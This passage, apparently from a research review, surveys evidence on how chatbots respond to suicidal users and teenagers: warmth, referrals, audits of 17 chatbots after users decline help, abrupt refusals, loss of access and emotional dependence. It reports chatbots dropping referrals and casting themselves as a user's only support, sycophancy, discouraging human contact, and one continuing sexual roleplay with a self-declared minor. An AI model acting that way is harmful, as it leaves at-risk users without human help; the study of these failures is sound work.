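Some of the extra disclosure came from a few participants' unfounded assumption that a company offering an empathetic chatbot would protect their information better. Teenagers could easily assume the same, and they have more to lose if they are wrong about who can read what they wrote.

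### A survey of adults with recent mental health problems

None of these studies focused on suicidal people. The most detailed evidence on this group comes from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026). The paper analysed 230 Reddit posts about AI and mental distress, then used the themes to write a survey for 202 American adults. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had a recent mental health problem. Just over half had suicidal thoughts during that year, and about one in ten had stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

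The survey included no minors, and the average age was 38. It also collected all its data at one time and relied on people's memories of up to a year of conversations, so its correlations can't establish cause and effect.

Participants could choose several reasons for turning to AI rather than to a person:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Feared judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
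| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

The wish not to burden others was also the most common answer when participants had to name a single main reason, although only 17.8% chose it. Most participants had access to care, since 71.3% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. The list offered more reasons related to other people than to access, which may have skewed the result.

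If the fear of being a burden is the main obstacle, a helpline number does nothing to ease it, or to ease some fears about professionals. One participant was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would look after him if she went into hospital. A reply that only repeated the advice to get help would not address her reason for not seeking it.

### What the survey found about warmth

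Participants who had experienced more warmth from chatbots reported better outcomes, such as feeling calmer afterwards (r = .36). This correlation is moderate, and means the two measures share about 13% of their variation. Varadarajan and colleagues adjusted for distress, several signs of risk and how often people used AI, but people who felt better may still have rated the warmth more generously, as in the crisis-line surveys.

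Help with organising thoughts was linked to good outcomes about as strongly (r = .35), and also to fewer bad ones. Among the 98 participants who answered a question about holding off from acting on suicidal or self-harm urges, this help had the strongest link to holding off of any chatbot behaviour (r = .39). So a chatbot may do as much good by helping a distressed person think as by being kind, and it can easily do both.

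Yet warmth came last when participants rated seven qualities they wanted in a chatbot's support. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations came first, followed by openness about privacy, practical guidance, respectful disagreement, recognising a crisis and asking what kind of help the person wanted.

Warmth was the lowest-rated quality, but it was still very important to most of them, averaging 3.99 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.46 for honesty. Nearly all of them had also experienced warmth from a chatbot, and people may undervalue what they already have. The ranking does suggest that a chatbot shouldn't be dishonest in order to seem warm, for example by claiming feelings or promising privacy it can't guarantee.

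Generic or repetitive replies, which 81.2% of participants had received, correlated with worse outcomes (r = .37) almost as strongly as sycophancy did (r = .39). This fits the complaints about formulaic replies from crisis text services and is a reason for caution about scripted crisis messages.

### Suggesting a professional or a friend

Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of participants. These suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86) or a trusted person (0.91, 0.59 to 1.39). But when chatbots suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer, participants were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (2.00, 1.34 to 3.49). This suggestion was also more strongly linked to contacting a professional than suggesting professional or crisis support was.

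Contacting a friend may be an easier first step, and the friend may then encourage the person to see a doctor. If so, chatbots have good reason to ask about friends and family as well as giving a crisis line number. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest contacting a friend to someone who has mentioned having one, and such people would be more likely to contact a friend anyway. The chatbot may also reserve crisis referrals for the most distressed users, who find it hardest to act on them.

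The lack of a link with professional help is weak evidence that referrals don't work. The confidence interval includes a considerable benefit, and 49% of participants were already in therapy, so the suggestion was nothing new to them. A 14-year-old's friend may be the same age and not know what to do, and a relative may be the person she is afraid of.

### Reliance and harmful replies

On average, participants with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits. In the whole sample, 74.8% found their conversations helpful often or very often, and 3.0% found them harmful that often. But those with suicidal thoughts reported more reliance on AI, more attachment to it and more harmful experiences.

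Of all participants, 54.0% had encountered at least one of three harmful chatbot behaviours: encouraging or normalising something harmful, discouraging them from talking to other people, or reinforcing a belief that had no basis. The share rose with risk, from 44.1% of those without active suicidal thoughts to 66.7% of those with them. Among the 21 participants who had recently been in a psychiatric hospital, it was 90.5%.

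People who used AI more often did not report more of these replies, so heavier use doesn't explain the pattern. People at higher risk may bring up subjects that chatbots handle badly, or they may interpret the same replies more negatively. Either way, a suicidal user's satisfaction with a chatbot is a poor measure of safety.

A minority of participants (21.8%) scored at or above the middle of the reliance scale. Reliance was most closely linked to chatbots acting like a therapist (r = .33), promising confidentiality (r = .28) and encouraging the user to keep talking (r = .24). A company could limit all three without making its chatbot less kind. Younger adults in the sample reported more reliance and more harmful replies than older ones, although they didn't use AI more often. Minors might fare even worse, but the survey can't show that.

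### Preferences for a crisis reply

The survey asked participants to rank six responses to a person who says they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to. The most popular response was to acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis resources. Showing the resources immediately came second. Participants were split on connecting the person to a human straight away, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

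Three of the six responses offered resources or a handoff to a human, and the other three kept the conversation going. Varadarajan and colleagues subtracted the average rank of the resource and handoff responses from the average rank of the other three. The result can range from +3, for someone who preferred all three resource and handoff responses to the others, to −3, for someone who preferred all the others.

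| Participants | Preference for resources or handoff |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more signs of high risk | +0.07 |

People closer to a crisis were therefore less keen on being passed to someone else. But a score of +0.07 means they had almost no preference either way, not that they rejected help. They were also answering a hypothetical question, and what people want from a crisis reply may differ from what keeps them safe. Still, policymakers who have never been suicidal should be careful about assuming that suicidal people share their preferences.

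### From disclosure to care

Even if a warm chatbot does bring out more disclosures, more people may not get help. In 1980, the psychiatrist David Goldberg and the social work researcher Peter Huxley described the route from distress to psychiatric care as a series of levels with a filter between each and the next. At every filter, some people drop out. Huxley, Krayer and colleagues (2023), in *The Goldberg–Huxley model of the pathway to psychiatric care*, give the original estimates for common disorders such as depression and anxiety:

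| Level | People per 1,000 in a year | Filter before the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has a disorder | 250 | Decides to see a doctor |
| 2. Sees a family doctor | 230 | The doctor recognises the disorder |
| 3. Has a recognised disorder | 140 | The doctor refers the patient |
| 4. Sees a mental health specialist | 17 | The specialist decides on admission |

The fifth level is hospital care. By these figures, 92% of people with a disorder saw a doctor, the doctor recognised the disorder in 61% of those, and only 12% of those recognised reached a specialist. Getting more people through one filter does little good if most are stopped at another. If all 250 had seen a doctor and nothing else had changed, the number reaching a specialist would have risen only from 17 to about 18.5. Doubling the referral rate would have raised it to 34.

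The numbers don't fit teenagers, because the review by Huxley and colleagues covers adults aged 18 to 65. Huxley and colleagues also call the estimate of 230 optimistic. *Utilization of health services in relation to mental health problems in adolescents*, a Norwegian study from 2006, cites findings that only 13% to 36% of adolescents with mental health problems seek professional help. It also describes a version of the model for adolescents, in which the first filter is whether the young person recognises the problem. A chatbot could plausibly help with this by telling a boy who thinks he is just lazy that he might be depressed.

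A young person who tells only a chatbot has not passed through a filter, because no doctor, parent or friend has found out. The original model does not include chatbots. *The effect of web based depression interventions on self reported help seeking*, a trial of online help for depression, criticised such models in 2006 for leaving out self-care and help from outside the health service. The criticism is fair, because people may recover without seeing a doctor. But when a teenager is in immediate danger, it matters a great deal whether another person knows.

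Warmth could lead more young people to disclose distress without leading more of them to get help. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 suicidal teenagers use a reserved chatbot, 40 tell it how they feel, and 10% of those 40, or four, then tell an adult. With a warmer chatbot, 60 disclose. If 10% of them tell an adult, the number rises to six, but if the conversation relieves some of them enough that only 5% do, it falls to three. The two chatbots lead to the same number telling an adult if the rate with the warmer one is about 6.7%. A study that counted only disclosures would favour the warmer chatbot in every case.

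Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. Many of the adults in Ajmani's study did something constructive after talking to a chatbot, such as contacting a friend, but the study had no comparison group. Varadarajan and colleagues also suggest that confiding in AI may give people fewer chances to learn whether others would mind listening.

The later filters would remain in any case. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, a review of research on family doctors, reports that lack of time makes it harder for them to assess suicide risk. It also describes people aged 16 to 25 who worried about losing their privacy and being given the label "risk". A teenager who has told a chatbot everything may still say very little in a ten-minute appointment, unless the chatbot has helped her work out what to say.

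## What happens when a chatbot refers, refuses or ends the conversation

Warmth matters little if the conversation stops. When a young person mentions suicide, a chatbot may respond in several ways that people loosely describe as shutting the conversation down, though they leave the user with very different amounts of support:

- A referral recommends a person or service outside the conversation. The chatbot can make one and keep talking.
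- A scripted crisis message shows helpline numbers, with or without a reply from the chatbot itself.
- A refusal declines the request or the whole subject, and sometimes ends the conversation.
- Loss of access removes the chatbot itself, for example because a company bars minors or retires a model.

A girl who is too frightened to phone anyone can tell the chatbot so if it gives her a referral, but not if it has closed her account.

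### Why suicidal people turn down help

A referral helps only if the person acts on it, and many people don't. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis line details while searching online about suicide went on to call. Many people who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis also miss their follow-up appointments. On average, programmes that encourage help-seeking have improved people's attitudes to it but not their behaviour.

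Part of the reason may be help negation, the tendency of people with more severe suicidal thoughts or symptoms to be less willing to accept help. With most illnesses, people become more willing to see a doctor as they get worse. In 2010, the psychologists Coralie Wilson and Frank Deane examined depression, anxiety and hopelessness as possible explanations. Hopelessness is an obvious candidate, because someone who believes that nothing will change has little reason to phone a stranger for help. But the link could also run the other way, since people who refuse help early may get worse without it.

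In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the adults at highest risk had the weakest preference for crisis resources or a handoff. A teenager who turns down a chatbot's offer of a helpline is therefore not necessarily safe, and may be in more danger than one who accepts. But help negation, in which people refuse help as their suicidal thoughts worsen, is only a tendency, and many severely suicidal people do contact crisis lines.

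### How 17 chatbots responded to a refusal

Nepal and colleagues tested what chatbots do after a user says no. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, 150 with each. Every conversation had three stages:

1. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts in one of 15 messages adapted from the Columbia scale. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five expressed active thoughts and five expressed an intention to act.
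2. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, starting with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user refused again after every reply that still contained a referral, up to ten times.
3. The user asked to change the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history.

The researchers defined a referral broadly, so a suggestion to talk to a friend counted as much as a crisis line number. One language model checked each reply for a referral during the conversation, and another later coded what else the chatbots had said.

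At first the chatbots behaved almost identically. All of them recommended outside help in every conversation, 99.7% of the time in the first reply. Nearly all of these referrals named a specific service, and 72.6% of the first replies also asked about the user's safety.

The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending outside help once the user had refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 persisted through an average of 0.01 of ten refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the recommendation after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending help after the tenth refusal.

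The table shows six of the chatbots. The three middle columns give the share of replies after a refusal, and the others give the share of conversations.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
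| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 78.1% | 99.2% | 94.6% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 19.2% | 83.5% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner tended to present themselves more often as the user's source of support (rho = −0.80, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers to a user with active suicidal thoughts. When the user declined, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The reply also included a question about safety but named nobody else who could help.

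This correlation is probably real but less precise than it looks. It is based on only 17 chatbots, several from the same companies. The behaviour that was hardest to code reliably was a chatbot presenting itself as the user's support. The study's coding model found this in 35.0% of a sample of replies, while another model with the same instructions found it in only 14.5%. The correlation still held when Nepal and colleagues compared only the replies to the first refusal (rho = −0.74).

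### Repeating the advice and replacing it

The audit is evidence that a chatbot can't protect a suicidal user just by repeating a referral. Gemini 3.7 Flash urged the user to seek outside help in nearly every reply, but it rarely asked whether the user was safe or offered to keep talking. It gave the same advice each time in different words, so the company had not simply attached a fixed script.

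The 17 chatbots urged outside help in 8,818 replies, but in only 2.0% of those did they ask what was keeping the user from getting it. A boy who thinks a helpline will send the police needs a different answer from one who has nowhere private to phone from, and a chatbot can't tell which answer to give if it doesn't ask.

The audit is equally strong evidence against warmth that replaces a referral. "I'm not going anywhere" may well comfort someone who feels abandoned, but it also implies that the chatbot will be enough, and nobody else learns that the user is in danger. Suicide prevention programmes instead train laypeople to persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it.

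A chatbot can stay with a user and keep pointing to other people, so a company doesn't have to choose between these faults. GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending outside help through an average of 8.17 refusals, and in nearly all of those replies it also asked about safety and offered to keep talking, though it rarely asked about barriers.

The number of refusals is also a crude measure of whether a chatbot gave up on the referral. The second stage ended at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that paused to ask what was wrong scored the same as one that never raised the referral again. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest score, yet it asked about safety after every refusal and returned to the referral in about three-quarters of its conversations. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also stopped early, almost never returned to it.

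Chatbots' responses depended partly on how much danger the user was in. After adjustment for differences between chatbots, they sustained 1.26 more refusals when the user had expressed an intention to act than when they had a passive wish to be dead. The odds of returning to the referral after the change of subject were also about ten times as high.

Newer versions persisted less than their predecessors in all five pairs that the researchers tested. Persistence fell most in OpenAI's models, by about half, while both Claude pairs had started close to zero. The change could equally be a decline in safety or a correction to nagging. No human took part in the audit, so it can't show how many reminders would lead a real person to call someone or to close the chat.

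The simulated user also had no stated age, and a chatbot told that the user was 14 might respond quite differently. The researchers used the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that companies may add to their apps.

### Simulated teenagers who declined help

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave its simulated users ages from 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. When a chatbot suggested outside help, the researchers copied the conversation and continued it in two versions, one where the teenager agreed and one where the teenager declined. Because the versions were identical up to that point, comparing them isolates the effect of the teenager's answer fairly well.

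When the teenager declined, the chatbots' failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points, and 17 of the 18 chatbots got worse. They more often failed to address the teenager's reliance on the AI. Nepal and colleagues found something similar with a user whose age was not specified.

The researchers then repeated the test, but also gave the chatbot the user's age range and instructed it to encourage support from trusted people, avoid emotional dependence and explain that it was not human. With these instructions, declining help raised the failure rate by only 1.6 points.

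That result supports the case for limits, because a chatbot told to keep some distance was much less likely to act as a substitute. But the instruction didn't forbid kindness, and it changed several things at once. It also didn't solve a more urgent problem, since the chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the relevant cases, with or without the instruction.

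Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a clue to why they drop the subject. In 6% of the cases that Mock and colleagues examined, the reasoning identified a risk but skipped or postponed a step that the clinicians' criteria required. This was almost always because the teenager had already refused. One chatbot's reasoning read, "Doesn't want to push counseling immediately since user already declined it."

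If a teenager refuses counselling, a chatbot could stop pressing for it, as a tactful friend might, and still ask whether the teenager is safe tonight. Pressing a frightened teenager can backfire. A refusal is still a poor reason to stop asking about safety, because people tend to refuse or avoid help as their suicidal thoughts worsen, a pattern called help negation.

No adolescents took part in this study or checked whether the simulated ones were realistic. Another language model scored the conversations, and its agreement with clinicians on the replies themselves was only moderate. Like the audit, the study measured what chatbots wrote, not what happened to anyone afterwards.

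### How people react to crisis messages

Few people seem to call a helpline because a chatbot told them to. None of the 53 adults in the study by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting one after talking to AI, although chatbots had repeatedly referred some of them. One person, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", gave up and went to sleep. Sixty per cent of the participants took another positive step: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative.

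Few of these adults were actively suicidal when they turned to AI, so many may not have needed a crisis line. The number is still worth displaying, because showing it takes almost no effort and could matter a great deal to the few who call. But because so few people use it, a company can't treat the number as a complete reply.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which users gave some reasons for ignoring such advice. One woman avoided 988 because she feared a visit from the police, and the service had checked her location on an earlier call. She has a disability and also found standard suggestions, such as taking a walk, insensitive. A man whose chatbot told him to see a doctor felt "infantilized" because he already knew that doctors existed. They objected mostly to advice that ignored their situation, which a kinder tone alone would not fix.

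Asking what might stop someone from using a crisis service may work better than repeating its number. In 2019, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock published a randomised trial on Koko, an online peer-support service, among users whose posts suggested a crisis. Everyone got details of crisis services, and some also got a short automated exchange about what might stop them from using those services. A common answer was that they just wanted to chat, much like the first refusal in the audit. Among those who answered a follow-up a few hours later, use of crisis services was 23% higher in the group that got the exchange. Only about 41% answered the follow-up, so the true effect could be smaller, but the evidence for simply repeating a number is weaker.

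A crisis message can also offer something to do immediately. In an example described by Ajmani and colleagues, Dobias and colleagues offered a short self-help exercise on the social network Tumblr to people who searched for terms such as "suicide". The exercise reduced self-hate, which may matter to people who aren't ready to talk to anyone.

There is very little research on how minors react to crisis messages. They may worry about privacy more than adults do, because their parents might find out. A 14-year-old who sees a crisis banner might think someone is reading her messages and stop writing. After a refusal, one adult in the study by Tang and colleagues similarly wondered what the company would do with what he had said. A sentence explaining who can see the conversation might prevent this, provided it is true.

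### Abrupt refusals

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a chatbot can cause psychological harm when it suddenly ends an emotional conversation with a distressed user for safety reasons. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". It is "secondary" because it comes from the safeguard and not from the original problem.

Ni and Yang think the harm happens in stages. A user confides in a chatbot and comes to feel understood. Then something the user writes triggers a safety rule, and the chatbot switches from sympathetic replies to a standard message. The user feels rejected or ashamed when they most need support, and becomes less willing to confide in a chatbot or a person again. Ni and Yang compare this to psychotherapy, where professional ethics treat ending treatment without any transition as abandonment.

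There is little direct evidence for this. Ni and Yang present one anonymised social media post, whose writer had felt complete empathy from a chatbot before a safety warning interrupted the conversation, and they cite earlier interviews in which users found such messages unsettling. They say they are offering a framework for research, not a demonstrated cause. The first stages are easy to believe, because most people dislike an abrupt brush-off. It is much less certain that a brush-off makes people less likely to seek help later, which is the claim that matters most for suicidal teenagers.

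Their proposed remedy is the Compassionate Completion Standard, which would replace the cut-off with a gradual ending. In outline, the chatbot would:

1. explain its safety limits before any crisis arises;
2. slow the conversation down and acknowledge what the user feels;
3. say plainly that a safety rule limits what it can discuss, and that this is not the user's fault;
4. offer two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to someone the user trusts, and ask what would make reaching out easier;
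5. plan the next step with the user, check that it suits them and explain how they can return.

Nobody has yet shown that this works. Ni and Yang call for randomised trials, which would also need to test whether the extra steps prolong dangerous conversations. The fourth step is promising because it includes asking about barriers, which chatbots in the audit rarely did.

Other parts look less suitable for minors. A teenager in immediate danger shouldn't have to go through several exchanges before the chatbot mentions a helpline. Some of the suggested wording is also in the relational style, such as taking a step together "within what's safe for both of us", which implies that the chatbot is at risk too. The standard calls its planning step a warm handoff, but the chatbot only helps the user prepare and doesn't connect them to anyone. A company could explain the limit kindly and offer choices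 without adopting the rest.

The study by Tang and colleagues provides more evidence on refusals, though its sample was small and included only adults. The researchers surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They counted both declining outright and steering a user towards another subject as refusals.

Survey participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07, both close to neutral. Participants rated the long-term effects (4.07) as better than the short-term ones (3.49). The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, and only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves. These ratings don't suggest that refusals are usually very harmful, but a few people could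 be badly harmed without changing the average much.

The interviews were more troubling. One user felt ashamed when the chatbot told her that a subject was inappropriate. Gentler redirections also bothered her because she learned to recognise the standard phrases in an apparently friendly reply, and she eventually preferred an outright refusal. Another user later accepted that the system was only trying to be safe, but added, "I still felt like nobody could help me."

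A man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend became angry and sad when it told him to seek help, but later decided that it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so the advice was much easier for him to follow than it would be for a 13-year-old who can't travel alone.

Most of the professionals defended referrals because they considered a chatbot's own crisis support too unpredictable, but they also recognised the drawbacks. One said that giving only a crisis number could make users feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Another said that clients may feel betrayed when she has to escalate their suicidal intent, but that she can work to repair the relationship afterwards. A chatbot cannot do this once it has ended the conversation. One professional suggested asking users which of two crisis services they would be more likely to contact, so that they still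 have a choice.

Tang and colleagues argue that the effect of a refusal depends on everything that came before it. Supporters of limits on warmth can use this to argue that a refusal can't feel like a friend's betrayal if the chatbot never acted as a friend. Opponents can use it to argue that a teenager who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts will feel rejected by a refusal, however reserved the chatbot was before. Both could be right, and the worst combination would be months of intimacy followed by a standard refusal.

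### Losing the chatbot altogether

Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters on 25 November 2025. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the service, describes weak enforcement and anecdotal reports that minors still gain access. Those who claim to be adults to get access may also lose any protections the company reserves for minors.

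In accounts collected for *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, some users argued that rules aimed at sexual content were too broad because they also removed comfort and creative play, which many teenagers valued more. One user stopped using a platform after it asked to verify their face. But the companies had good reason to restrict sexual content, since the same study describes a chatbot that continued a sexual roleplay after the user said they were underage.

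*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that people whose relationships with a chatbot end through updates, safety measures or shutdowns describe grief comparable to that of losing a person. These accounts show that some people suffer, but not how many or for how long.

No published study appears to have measured what happened to the minors who lost access to Character.AI. Some may have turned to friends or family, some to a different chatbot and some to nobody. Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it, before and after the ban. Minors who evaded the ban would make any effect look smaller than it was.

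The closest evidence to a measured effect comes from adults. In 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay, and *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treated the sudden change as a natural experiment. The share of posts related to mental health on the Replika forum on Reddit rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026).

That is a fivefold increase, but only about one additional post in every 200. Given the timing, the update probably caused the change in what people posted. It is harder to tell how much their mental health worsened, because upset users may simply have posted more. And because Replika had removed a sexual feature that no minor should have had, the result is weak evidence about what happens to a teenager who loses a sympathetic listener.

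*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), by the same researchers, compares this reaction with the reaction when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. It reports that both changes provoked a backlash, but that Replika users expressed more sadness and used more language suggesting poor mental health. In both groups, this kind of language was more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. People often predict their own grief badly, so the mourning they expected is better evidence of attachment than of harm.

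After protests in August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o, the model many ChatGPT users considered the warmest. The Guardian reported that OpenAI retired it for good on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, quotes a user who wrote, "I am in full grief mode today." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning, but also users who mainly complained that GPT-4o's replacement reasoned badly.

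Many of these users called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) points out that nobody had tested such claims, and concludes from its own assessment that empathy was not what had changed. If that is right, some users were reacting to the loss of a familiar voice rather than to less empathy. A company that wants to make its chatbot more reserved with minors could then avoid some of the distress by giving notice and changing it gradually. Teenagers who have only known the reserved version would not experience this loss, although they might still miss out on any benefit of a warmer one.

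## Emotional dependence: what it is and how strong the evidence is

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is reliance on it for comfort that the user finds hard to reduce and that impairs their life or replaces human support. A girl who could easily stop isn't dependent, however much she enjoys the conversations, and neither is a boy who would struggle to stop but who sleeps well, keeps up at school and still confides in his friends. A user can also grieve for a lost chatbot without having been dependent on it.

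### Dependence and what resembles it

Researchers use the word "dependence" loosely. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Some used "dependence" as a synonym for addiction, some used it to mean letting AI do one's thinking, and several never defined it. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT and one who can't get through an evening without it could get similar scores on some questionnaires.

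| Term | What it describes | Why it isn't dependence by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | How often or how long someone uses a chatbot | The user may be able to stop easily |
| Liking | Enjoying the conversations | People enjoy many things they can do without |
| Attachment | A lasting bond with the chatbot | Healthy relationships involve attachment too |
| Reliance for want of anyone else | Using the only comfort available | The user might prefer a person if there were one |

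Attachment is the hardest of these to tell apart from dependence. Under the criteria in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026), a bond is an attachment only if it lasts, the person tries to stay close, separation upsets them, and the relationship matters to them. A child's bond with a grandmother, for example, meets all four criteria.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* uses a measure closer to the definition above. The measure combines one-sided intimacy with signs of lost control, such as relapse, distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and continued use despite bad consequences. Its scores are not a diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* evaluates another questionnaire, which has no cutoff score for dependence.

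Estimates of how many people are dependent therefore mean little. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, cite a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. A label that fits three-quarters of users probably covers a lot of ordinary use. The reviewers also point out that nobody has checked these questionnaires against clinicians' assessments.

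### Three invented cases

A 16-year-old boy who talks to a chatbot for half an hour every night and sees his friends most days may be attached to the chatbot, but he isn't dependent on it. He would be dependent if he kept trying to cut down and failed, and was also losing sleep or had stopped telling his friends anything.

A 14-year-old girl has fallen out with her friends, doesn't trust her parents and confides only in a chatbot. She would find it hard to give up, but perhaps only because she has no one else, and it can't have replaced support she never had. Her response to a kind teacher who offers to talk would be more informative. If she accepts, she was relying on the chatbot because she had no one better. If she keeps turning people down because the chatbot is easier, she is probably becoming dependent. A questionnaire she fills in on a single day can't distinguish the two, and making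 the chatbot colder wouldn't give her anyone else to confide in.

The definition of emotional dependence rightly leaves out secrecy, because most of the young people in the RAND survey who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody that they did so. A 15-year-old who hides his chatbot use from his parents may be embarrassed, or he may be asking about something they would punish. If he hides it because they told him to stop and he can't, the secrecy is a sign of dependence. Whatever the reason, hiding it makes him less safe, since his parents can't respond to what they don't know about.

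Real cases can be just as hard to classify. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes an isolated person who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one chatbot over more than a year. When an update made the chatbot more distant, the user felt rejected, grieved, and then stopped using it. The user was clearly attached to the chatbot, but it is debatable whether someone who managed to quit was dependent on it.

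### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran the best-known trial on the subject. They asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a version of ChatGPT that used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to conversations about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

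One questionnaire measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Another measured problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences. Someone who is dependent as this report defines it would score high on both.

The table gives the regression coefficients for two of the outcomes. Positive numbers mean more loneliness or more dependence.

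| Comparison | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Dependence (scale 1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 |

All of these effects are small, and dependence was low when first measured, averaging 1.45 after the first week. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, the researchers didn't measure dependence before then, so the trial can't detect any that developed in the first few days.

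Time spent using the chatbot had the clearest link with dependence, but the researchers did not randomise it. People who chose to talk for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. The chatbot may have caused this, or their lives may have got worse during the month and led them to use it more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

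The comparison of voices is the trial's most relevant evidence on warmth. OpenAI's model was instructed to be professional in one voice, where it gave empathetic replies in 28.5% of messages, and responsive and expressive in the other, where it did so in 42.7%. The more expressive voice did not make people more dependent. Among heavy users, it was the neutral voice that was associated with less socialising and more problematic use, compared with text. The trial therefore does not support the idea that a colder manner is safer.

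But the analysis may make the expressive voice look safer than it is. People used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and Fang and colleagues adjusted for this difference. If an engaging voice keeps people talking and long conversations make them dependent, the adjustment leaves out part of the harm that the trial was meant to measure.

The result for personal topics is also hard to apply to teenagers who seek comfort, because participants had to discuss the topic in each day's prompt. A later paper on a trial with the same design states its main finding in its title, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), and also reports that the conversations shifted people's preferences even when people had not chosen to have them.

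One exploratory finding fits the division of warmth into parts. Participants who thought the chatbot recognised their feelings and expressed concern socialised more with people by the end of the trial. Those who thought it shared their feelings, or who saw it as a friend, were more dependent. These are correlations with opinions participants gave after the trial, so they prove little, but they are what we would expect if a chatbot's claims to have feelings did more harm than its expressions of concern.

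### Trials of relational chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report the most useful trial for judging limits on an AI's relational style, because they varied the style itself. They altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to intensely sociable. The sociable versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences and acted as if they were invested in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to discuss either personal matters or politics with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

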